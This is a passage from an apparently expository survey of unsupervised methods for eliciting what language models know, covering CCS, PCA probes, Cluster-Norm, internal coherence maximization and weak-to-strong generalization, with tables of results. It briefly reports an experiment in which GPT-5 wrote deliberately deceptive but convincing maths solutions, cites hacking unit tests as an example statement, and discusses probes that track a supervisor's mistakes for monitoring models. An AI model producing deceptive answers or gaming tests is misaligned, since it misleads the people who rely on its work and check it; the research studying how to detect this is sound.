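| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat direct questioning by 4 points, and more than half of that gain came from T5. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and the supervised probe. It also depended less on the wording of the prompt. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts for the same dataset was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for direct questioning.

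For a student trained on weak labels, it matters more whether CCS still works when the model's output is wrong. The team put absurd answers before each question, such as a human life expectancy of 10 years. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. None of the other five models was misled nearly as much, so this was effectively a test of one model. Putting correct answers before the question had a similar effect, which suggests that the unusual format may have confused UnifiedQA more than the falsehoods did.

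Another test gave clearer evidence that CCS doesn't just recover the model's output. The researchers used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They put "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, before the review, so the output at the last token should carry little information about the answer. CCS was 93.7% accurate on Amazon reviews, compared with 71.6% for their best method based on the output. The quirky models were later a harder test, because their finetuning had rewarded wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained without labels also generalized well from truthful to untruthful contexts in the middle layers.

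### What the consistency loss adds

Burns, Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They subtracted the activations of each "no" text from those of its "yes" text and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences varied most. They then classified each question by which side of zero its difference fell on along that direction. This method had an average accuracy of 70.1%, about one percentage point below CCS. In 2023, Scott Emmons argued from such comparisons that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the new loss adds little. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues largely agreed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), after PCA and CCS gave similar answers in their own experiments.

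This doesn't make consistency irrelevant, because PCA on contrast pairs rewards it too. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why. Let *X* be the position of a "yes" text along some direction and *Y* the position of its "no" text. Both average zero after the subtraction in step 3, so

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*].

The first two terms are large if the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term raises the variance if the two texts lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore favors much the same properties as CCS, so their similar results don't show that either method would work without those properties. The results do suggest that the exact form of the loss matters little. Fry, Fallows and colleagues also designed a different loss in *Comparing Optimization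 Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. At one setting, it gave a probe with weights very similar to those of the CCS probe, and there was tentative evidence of higher accuracy at a better setting.

Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, asked how much better CCS is than no training. He tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easy datasets, probes with random weights averaged 75%, partly because the scoring rule reverses the predictions of any probe that scores below 50%. One of the creators of CCS replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

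Roger also found that CCS probes are often inconsistent on questions they weren't trained on. A probe that ignored its input and always answered 0.4 would have a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, and CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that on new questions. Such probes often accepted or rejected both texts in a pair. Their final answers were still mostly right, because they tended to be more confident in the correct direction. Roger explains this by suggesting that CCS finds a part of the activations that is useful for judging truth, but not a feature that behaves like a probability of being true. That weakens the original argument, which relied on consistency to identify the truth.

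The reply was that a method that needs no labels can train on the questions it has to answer, so its behaviour on new questions matters less. That is fair if the only aim is to sort a fixed set of questions, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to keep using the probe to monitor a model.

### Twenty perpendicular probes

Roger also tested Collin Burns's hope that a model contains only a few truth-like features. He ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. Over 20 rounds, average accuracy fell only slightly, especially on UnifiedQA, where it went from 92% to 91% after the first round. He concluded that there are many truth-like features and that identifying the model's beliefs among them might be hard.

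In reply to Roger, a creator of CCS said he thought the 20 directions might all represent the same feature. Suppose every true statement has activations near (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one near (−1, −1, …, −1). Then each coordinate separates true from false perfectly, and the coordinates are all perpendicular, but they all detect the same distinction. Roger's results fit this explanation, because accuracy fell to about 50% for both CCS and supervised probes when he removed the single direction that runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones.

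One could decide between these views by checking whether the 20 probes disagree about any questions. If they all classify the questions the same way, it doesn't matter which one is used. They could not disagree much on Roger's datasets, because all of them were accurate and people knew the answers to the questions. The relevant disagreements would be on programs like the "/safedir" one, where a probe for truth and a probe for the reviewer's opinion should give different answers.

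### Any property of the questions will do

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss can't distinguish these probes. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions and write *h* = 1 for questions that have it and *h* = 0 for the rest. The property could be "the answer is yes", "the reviewer would say yes" or "the question has an even number of letters". Now let the probe give

*p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*.

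Suppose a probe outputs *h*, the value (0 or 1) of some binary property, for a statement and 1 − *h* for its negation. The consistency term is then (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = 0. The confidence term is min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0. The final answer is the average of *h* and 1 − (1 − *h*), which is *h*. So for every binary property, some probe reports exactly that property with zero loss.

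Real probes never reach exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes with an imperfect loss. The original confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues first make it symmetric by taking the minimum over *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. They then take any probe and any property, and subtract both of the probe's probabilities from 1 on each question where its answer differs from the property. For example, a pair with 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and both pairs have a corrected loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The new probe therefore has the same loss as the original, but its answers match the chosen property.

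These theorems show that a low loss isn't evidence that a probe has found the truth. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that CCS will find an arbitrary property in practice. A linear probe can detect a property only if the activations represent it in a suitable linear form, and training must also reach that probe before other low-loss probes. The reviewer's opinion is much more likely to meet both conditions than the number of letters in a question, which would probably meet neither.

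Linearity is also a weaker restriction than it seems. UnifiedQA's activations have 1,024 dimensions, and when there are fewer training pairs than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any assignment of answers to those pairs, including a random one. Because so many different probes fit the training pairs, the feature that training finds depends mainly on which one is most prominent.

### Banana, shed and Alice

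Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the text. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and two versions of T5 with 11 billion each. In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest.

CCS, PCA and a standard clustering method all recovered the sentiment of the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations when the reviews had no extra words. With the extra words, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and the clustering method sorted the reviews by the extra word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, so it was random which of them learned the word. On a set of topic questions, however, PCA and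 clustering still found the right answers in Chinchilla, and the version of T5 finetuned to follow instructions was less affected.

Real data seldom contain such an obvious distraction, so the next experiment used an opinion as the distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her opinion, chosen at random, on whether the review was positive. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The instruction-tuned T5 showed a clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

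This looks like the failure CCS was supposed to avoid, in which a probe tracks what someone else thinks. But Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe might have learned only whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt, which would give identical results without any representation of Alice's beliefs.

In a third experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice named the topic of a text correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. It did not state her opinion about the new text. When the new text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answer. The other two models showed no clear effect. This experiment is the closest of the three to imitating a supervisor, because the probe has to apply Alice's habit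 to a new case, and its results are also the most mixed.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to affect future methods too. They doubt that there are only a few candidates to check, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Each person's beliefs will also be roughly consistent, so further logical tests may not exclude them. The same objection applies to internal coherence maximization, which checks whether answers to different questions fit together, if the reviewer's answers also fit together.

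### Removing a distraction

The word "Banana" appears in both halves of a pair, so a probe that only detected it would give both texts the same probability and have a high loss. At first sight, then, CCS shouldn't be able to learn "Banana".

Laurito and colleagues explain why subtracting the overall averages doesn't remove the effect of the extra word. Models seem to represent some combinations of features, such as "ends in Banana and says positive", along separate directions, so the difference between "positive" and "negative" texts may depend on the extra word. Suppose that, along some direction, the two halves of a pair are 3 units apart if the prompt ends in "Banana" and 1 unit apart if it ends in "Shed". Subtracting the overall averages removes the mean difference of 2, leaving +1 for every Banana pair and −1 for every Shed pair. CCS and PCA are designed to find this kind of clean separation.

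Their remedy, Cluster-Norm, changes only the normalization. It averages the two halves of each pair, groups similar pairs together, and then subtracts the averages within each group. If the groups are Banana and Shed, it subtracts 3 from one and 1 from the other, which removes the difference between them. The truth feature remains because each group still contains some reviews for which "positive" is true and some where it is false. The table gives the accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights.

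| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary normalization | Cluster-Norm | Probe with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. On Mistral-7B, Alice's opinion lowered the accuracy of CCS, but only a few probes learned her opinion. Opinions distracted probes more often on the other models, though still less than in the original experiments. They couldn't reproduce the original result with Alice's dislike of capitalism on any of three models, and ordinary CCS was already accurate on all three.

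Cluster-Norm works on Alice's opinion because the prompt states it in both halves of the pair. Within the group where she says "positive", agreeing with Alice is the same as ending in "positive", and the subtraction removes both. But the prompt doesn't mention a reviewer's opinion of the "/safedir" program. If the model computes that opinion only when it processes the proposed answer, the opinion differs between the two halves just as truth does, so grouping by their average can't isolate it. Laurito and colleagues state that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it attributes to someone else.

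Grouping can also remove the information that separates true statements from false ones. The method assumes that the average of the two halves contains no information about the right answer, but both halves contain the review and therefore its sentiment. If the groups happened to be positive and negative reviews, the true statements within each group would all end in the same word, so the subtraction would remove the difference between true and false. This doesn't seem to have happened in the experiments, but the paper lists the assumption as one that needs more study.

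The same reasoning shows why CCS depends on balanced data. If nearly all the answers in a dataset are "yes", then "true" nearly coincides with "ends in yes", and step 3 removes much of the truth signal. All the original experiments used balanced sets, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that imbalance can make the method fail. Canavan and colleagues later studied both distraction and imbalance on more realistic data.

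### Consistency under rephrasing

Rewording a question shouldn't change its answer, which suggests another consistency test, one that probes trained without labels often fail. Farquhar and colleagues used a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and added an instruction to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. On Chinchilla, this made all their unsupervised probes more accurate, although the instruction doesn't affect which answers are true. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test with Mistral-7B on different claims, and one version of their instruction attributed the answers to a fictional Professor Smith.

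| Prompt | CCS | PCA | Probe with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| With the instruction | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| With the instruction, as Professor Smith | 76% | 79% | 81% |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the activations held as much linear information about the truth in each case. The prompts changed how easily a search without labels could find that information. Cluster-Norm made almost no difference here. Training on several prompts at once does not seem to solve the problem either, since Farquhar and colleagues saw no major effect when they used many templates instead of one.

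A developer can also reward this kind of consistency during ordinary finetuning, without a probe. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues argue that a student that has learned the right task should be consistent, including across many prompts. When training on weak labels, they added a term to the loss that penalizes the student for changing its prediction when the input is rephrased, but this gave no improvement.

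One likely reason is that imitating the supervisor is also consistent under rephrasing. If the variables in the "/safedir" program are renamed, the reviewer will miss the flaw again. The penalty is zero whether the student gives both versions a 95% chance of being correct or gives both a 5% chance. The penalty affects only mistakes that depend on the wording, and a large student may not copy many of those anyway, because they look like random noise in the labels.

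The test may be more useful for checking the supervisor. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) asks a weak model the same multiple-choice question several times, reordering the choices each time, and uses all the answers as weak labels. If the answer changes with the order, the supervisor was probably guessing, and a developer can give that question less weight. A supervisor that makes the same mistake every time would still look reliable. Nora Belrose and colleagues at EleutherAI applied the same requirement to probes in 2024 with VINC-S, a relative of CCS. It looks for a direction that gives the same answer to paraphrases of a question and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. A direction that tracks a reviewer's settled opinion would also meet both requirements.

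## Consistency across a whole set of labels

Negations and paraphrases connect a question only to other versions of itself, but answers to different questions also constrain each other. If the "/safedir" program is flawed, then a program that checks for "/uploads" in the same way is also flawed, so the two should get the same label. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that are consistent with each other across a whole set of questions. ICM needs no human labels and, unlike CCS, uses only the model's predictions, not its activations.

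### Labels that predict one another

A base model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt lists several questions with their labels and ends with a new question, the model predicts the label that best continues the pattern. ICM uses this ability to score a set of labels. It removes each label in turn, has the model predict it from all the others, and adds up the log-probabilities:

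*P* = Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other examples with their labels),

where *x*ᵢ is a question and *y*ᵢ is its label. Wen and colleagues call this sum mutual predictability. The full score also penalizes contradictions:

score = *αP* − (number of contradictions).

The weight *α* starts at 50. Two labels contradict each other if, for example, they mark two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, or mark both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

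The team illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are automatic checks of a program, and hacking them means passing them without doing the intended task. Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. If exactly one statement in each pair is true, only four of the sixteen possible labellings remain, and the labels of statements 2 and 4 determine the rest. To illustrate the score with invented numbers, suppose that when either statement 2 or 4 is labelled true, the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for the other, and when either is labelled false, it gives "false" a probability of 0.7 for the other.

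| Statement 2 | Statement 4 | Sum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | −0.21 |
| False | False | −0.71 |
| True | False | −3.51 |
| False | True | −3.51 |

The mixed labellings score badly because few definitions of "harmless" would include both honesty and test-hacking. The completely reversed labelling scores much better, since it is what we would get if "harmless" meant "harmful". The correct labelling scores highest only because the model has also learned what "harmless" means. This lets ICM identify which group of statements is true, which CCS can't do from its loss alone.

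Without the penalty for contradictions, giving every example the same label can score best. After a hundred examples marked "true", a model will predict "true" for the next one. If it gives each of these labels a probability of 99%, their log-probabilities add up to about −1. For a hundred correct labels that it predicts with 80% probability, the total is about −22. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, met the same problem with a similar objective, the joint probability of all the labels. They rewarded the model for using all the possible answers about equally often, which suits balanced data.

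ICM's penalty rules out uniform labels when the examples are pairs of opposite comparisons, because giving both comparisons the same label is a contradiction. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty, the search almost always ended in uniform labels on Alpaca, a set of comparisons between replies to users, but rarely on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The penalty gives only partial protection on arithmetic problems, because marking every solution "false" creates no contradiction.

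There are far too many possible labellings to score them all, so ICM searches step by step.

1. Choose eight examples at random and give them random labels.
2. Pick a new example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the examples involved and keep the one with the best score.
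4. Accept the change if the score rises. If it falls, accept the change only with some probability, which is smaller for larger falls and shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early on, a technique called simulated annealing, lets the search escape from poor starting labels. In tests with 128 examples, ICM needed two to four steps per example on average. The resulting labels can then be used as examples in a prompt or as finetuning data.

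### Results without human labels

Wen and colleagues finetuned Llama base models on labels that ICM had produced using those same models. They used the 8-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to GSM8K problems and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. For comparison, they finetuned the models on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model. The last column gives the accuracy after finetuning on the labels that came with each dataset, which for Alpaca are human judgements.

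| Task | Base model, no examples | CCS | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | about 65% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The last task is the closest to having a weak human supervisor. The task is to judge which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, is more likely to be the man's. The correct answers are known, and five experienced annotators got only about 60% right, while ICM reached about 80% without any help from them. But unlike in the "/safedir" case, people mostly can't tell the answer, so there is no widely shared human mistake that the method could pick up instead of the truth.

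The team also trained a chat assistant. They used ICM with the base model behind Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model, which scores replies, on these labels and used its scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. A second assistant was trained the same way from high-quality human labels. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored the two assistants about equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

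In these experiments, human labels became more useful relative to ICM as the model improved. In an earlier version, which used the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reward model and assistant trained with ICM both beat the ones trained on human labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the ICM reward model was worse on average than one trained on the same number of human labels. Most of the reward models were close to guessing on two difficult test sets, while the one trained from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues suggest that ICM can't go beyond what a model already knows, while good labels can teach it something new. They expect ICM to outperform human labels again once models are far better than people at the task.

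### Coherent errors and random errors

A base model might perform well despite wrong labels, in which case any labels of similar accuracy would have worked as well. To test this, the team made label sets as accurate as ICM's but with randomly placed errors. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results when used as examples in a prompt.

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) repeated this control on a different kind of task. They used ICM to infer how people from a given country, or supporters of a given American party, would answer survey questions, and then put the inferred answers in a prompt to predict further answers. Equally accurate but less coherent labels lowered the accuracy of these predictions by about eight percentage points on both sets of survey questions. On the questions about countries, prompts with the less coherent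 labels did no better than prompts with no examples.

Random errors make it harder for a model to infer what the examples have in common, whereas ICM's errors fit a single concept that the model already has. These controls therefore show that coherent labels convey a concept well, but not that the concept is the right one. A coherent set of wrong labels should convey a wrong concept just as effectively.

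Starting the search from eight wrong labels instead of eight random ones lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. The search can recover from a bad start because later steps can correct the first labels. But eight wrong answers to unrelated questions don't form a coherent false view, so the test provides little evidence about whether the search could recover from one.

ICM also fails when the model has no reason to connect the task with the right concept. Wen and colleagues imagined a user who prefers poems that mention the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at predicting which poems this user would prefer. Llama can surely tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in the task suggests that this makes a poem better. A few labelled examples would probably have revealed the pattern. Without them, ICM can only find a concept that the model already associates with the wording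 of the task, such as a more usual idea of good poetry. Those labels would also be coherent, so the failure wouldn't show in their score.

### Simpler methods that do as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much of ICM's performance depends on mutual predictability. They tried the method's other components separately and together, without computing the sum *P*.

The simplest ingredient was a prompt with randomly labelled examples. On GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA, this closed between 53% and 93% of the performance gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within one percentage point of the best results with correct labels. Even with wrong labels, examples show a model the format and subject of a task, which may be all it needs. *Unsupervised Elicitation* had measured ICM's gains against a baseline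 without such examples.

The benefit of random labels has limits. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that as a prompt grows, random labels eventually make a model's predictions much worse. Random labels also had limits on GSM8K, where accuracy stopped rising at about 61% with them but reached about 68% with correct labels.

Bootstrapping closed much of this remaining gap. Shrivastava and colleagues first had the model label some questions without examples. They put eight of these predictions, four "true" and four "false", in a new prompt and had the model label more questions. They used the new predictions as examples in a longer prompt. After each round, they removed contradictions by keeping the answer the model was most confident in and changing any labels that conflicted with it. With prompting, bootstrapping with this correction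 closed 83% to 100% of the gap. With finetuning, it closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. Using only the most confident predictions as examples added little.

For Alpaca and GSM8K, even a method without bootstrapping nearly matched finetuning on correct labels. The model labeled questions without examples, removed the contradictions, and finetuned on the result, repeating this for each new batch of questions.

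So a developer can get ICM's results without its search, which is also very slow. Each step recomputes the probability of every existing label, so the total work grows with the square of the number of examples. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama on four powerful processors, while bootstrapping took about 40 minutes to label 1,000.

Mutual predictability itself may still be necessary. In bootstrapping, the model chooses each new label to fit those already in the prompt, which tends to make the labels predict one another. Gadetsky and colleagues showed that a procedure of this kind implicitly maximizes the joint probability of all the labels. The procedure raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K by 39 percentage points, close to the result with correct examples. Repeated finetuning has a similar effect because the model labels each batch after training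 on the labels of earlier ones. The simpler methods therefore probably still favor labels that predict one another, even though they drop the explicit objective.

Shrivastava and colleagues also give several reasons to be cautious about the original results.

- The contradiction rule for TruthfulQA used the correct labels. It forced two answers to the same question to have the same label if both were true or both were false. One question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the model recognized any one of them as wrong, the rule marked the others as wrong too. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is therefore not fully unsupervised.
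- The original prompts ended in a stray space, which leads Llama models to expect a number next. Removing it improved the results without examples a little and the results with random labels more. Some of ICM's advantage may therefore come from a poor baseline.
- Using the official code and settings, they couldn't reproduce the results they tried. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. As with Intuitor, a developer without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop.

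The good results also depended on small datasets. When the number of examples rose from roughly 2,000 to 30,000, finetuning on correct labels became about 10 percentage points more accurate. The unsupervised methods improved less or not at all, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues think that training on many correct labels teaches a model something new, while training on a few thousand mostly draws out what it already knows. They therefore call matching the results of a few thousand correct labels on these tasks "not a very high bar".

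They also built a probe based on mutual predictability, and it did about as well as CCS on several datasets. In hindsight this didn't surprise them, because a probe whose labels are easy to predict from one another separates the two groups by a wide margin, which CCS's confidence term also rewards. All these tests used balanced data in which no other feature was more salient than the truth.

### Coherence as a short description

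Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability under a model, with each answer predicted from the ones before it:

*χ* = Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, the earlier examples with their answers).

Mutual predictability differs only in using the later answers as well. (*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) uses the word "coherence" for something else, giving consistent answers to equivalent inputs.)

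The most coherent set of answers may not include the most likely answer to each question. In one example, people choose sauces for burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, and people never put it on only one of them. Mustard on a burger and ketchup on fries each have a probability of 0.35, but the combination has a probability of only 0.175. Choosing the most likely sauce for each dish separately gives mustard and ketchup, but the most coherent choice is mayonnaise on both.

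The theory also explains why bootstrapping resembles ICM. Suppose a model labels questions one at a time, sampling each label according to its probability given all the earlier labels. By the chain rule of probability, the model's chance of producing a particular set of labels equals that set's joint probability, so it produces more coherent sets more often.

Coherence has a second meaning in terms of compression. An event with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to describe with the best possible code, so a set of answers takes *L* = −*χ* bits. Maximizing coherence therefore means choosing the answers with the shortest description, where the pretrained model supplies the code. Learning theory has long used short descriptions to prevent overfitting, because there are few of them and one is unlikely to fit the data by luck. With *N* correctly labelled questions drawn at random, Qiu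 and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on labelled questions| ≤ √[(2*L* + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*].

With 1,000 labelled questions and *δ* = 0.05, a set of answers that takes 50 bits has an overall accuracy within 23 percentage points of its accuracy on the labelled questions. For a set that takes 10 bits, the difference is at most 11 points.

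The inequality can't directly justify ICM, because ICM has no labelled questions and the inequality is uninformative when *N* = 0. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining has already supplied the labels, because the model learned from an enormous amount of text. They conjecture that maximizing coherence under such a model amounts to fitting labels while keeping the description short, but they have only a heuristic argument for this.

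They prove that the best code comes from the model closest to the distribution that generated the data, where "best" means maximizing a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases. As they point out, this doesn't show that coherence beats other ways of preventing overfitting in practice, and they haven't run that comparison.

The theory also poses a problem for elicitation because it measures accuracy as agreement with answers drawn from the distribution that generated the data. If a pretrained model is the natural choice because it approximates that distribution, then the distribution is mostly human writing. The theorem would then favour the kind of answers people write, which are true only where people tend to be right.

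### Coherent but false

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method might settle on a consistent set of falsehoods, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has seen much factual text, so answers that contradict that text have low coherence. They add the condition that the true answers must be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the model. They accept that the method may reach a "coherent-but-false equilibrium" if this condition fails.

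Even that condition doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose a popular myth gives consistent wrong answers to 20 questions. Say the true answers take 14 bits, the myth's answers take 10, and an average draw from the model takes 18. The true answers are then more coherent than the average draw, but a search for the most coherent set will still return the myth's answers. The search is guaranteed to return the true answers only if they are more coherent than every rival set. That is a much stronger assumption, and it is essentially the claim about salience that the argument for these methods has depended on from the start.

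Their experiments gave mixed results. In the most encouraging one, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems, as well as deliberately wrong but convincing ones. When a model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But across a group of about five related problems, the honest solutions made one another more predictable than the deceptive ones did. This fits the idea that lies are hard to keep consistent, although the wrong solutions weren't written to be consistent with one another.

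In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, then repeatedly rewrote each answer in light of the others. After many rounds, it answered the scientific questions in the style of the emotional ones, describing photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose a setting where this effect was especially clear, but the experiment still shows that answers can become more coherent by sharing a style, without becoming more accurate.

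A third experiment tested accuracy directly. A Llama model with one billion parameters repeatedly answered 100 GSM8K problems, using its earlier answers as examples. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 46%, but much of that gain had disappeared by the end.

Studies of opinions show more directly that coherent labels aren't necessarily true. In the surveys that Mahbub and colleagues used, Democrats and Republicans disagree about many questions, so their answers can't all be true. ICM inferred both parties' views from the same model, depending on which party the prompt named. Its labels worked as well as the real survey results when used as examples for predicting further answers, with accuracy of 81.9% versus 81.0% for political groups and 71.7% versus 71.2% for countries.

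The method worked less well for groups whose views the model knew poorly or whose members had no common view. It brought no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or political independents, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. With OLMo-3-7B, the smallest model tested, using ICM's labels as examples gave worse results than using no examples on three of four datasets. These failures fit the idea that ICM needs a pattern that the model already represents clearly, though that pattern can be anyone's views.

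Moral questions may have no labels to compare with other than human judgements. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei used ICM on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On about 2,000 everyday moral claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. For three of the four models, finetuning on these labels did slightly better than finetuning on human labels. On a second set of questions, which covered several kinds of moral reasoning, the gains varied widely.

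| Model and kind of question | Without ICM | With ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, common sense | 65% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, utilitarian | 52% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, common sense | 67% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B, utilitarian | 49% | 60% |

The utilitarian questions ask which of two similar events is more pleasant, which depends more on weighing details than on a familiar rule.

In both sets, "accurate" means agreeing with the people who labelled the questions. The first set's creators describe it as a record of what participants thought, not of what is right. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have latent moral reasoning abilities, but an ability to predict common moral opinion would explain the results equally well.

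They also tested whether models affirm the same human rights for 213 groups of people. Base models failed in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9%, and ICM in 4.1%. But the desired answer is "true" for every statement, so ICM's tendency to drift towards uniform labels would improve this score regardless of what the model had learned about rights.

A code reviewer's mistakes can also form a coherent set. ICM doesn't use the reviewer's verdicts, which is an advantage over training on weak labels. But if most programmers make the same mistake, the pattern is already in the pretraining text, and ICM may find it.

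## Supervisor mistakes that the model can easily predict

Confidence and consistency objectives can bring out the truth only if training leads the model to the truth more readily than to the supervisor's judgement. Burns and colleagues saw an encouraging sign that it does, since larger students agreed less with their supervisors, especially on questions the supervisors got wrong. This is surprising because every student was trained to fit the weak labels, and a larger model has more capacity to fit them. Earlier work on distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions, had also found models unexpectedly bad at reproducing them.

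Part of the effect is arithmetic, because a student that disagrees with a supervisor's wrong answer to a yes-or-no question must be right. A large student that knows more answers will therefore copy fewer mistakes, even if it could have predicted the supervisor perfectly. The finding describes what large students did with these labels and doesn't establish which mistakes they could represent.

Burns and colleagues also warn that human supervisors may differ from small models, because pretraining prepares a model to predict people's judgements. A reviewer's mistake about the "/safedir" program could be much easier for the model to learn than a small model's mistake about a science question. To see how much this matters, they built supervisors whose mistakes were easy to predict.

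### Equally accurate labels with different mistakes

The first experiment used linear probes on the activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family, recorded on SciQ science questions. Each supervisor was a probe that used only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 numbers in the activations. The student was a probe that used all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the rest zero weight. The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions, reached accuracies between 58% and 85%, and labelled another 13,000 questions for the student.

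The student barely improved on its supervisors. It agreed with them much more often than they were right, so it had learned many of their mistakes, even though its input activations contained all the information it needed to do better.

Burns and colleagues then took the correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels, because the mistakes had no pattern to learn and averaged out.

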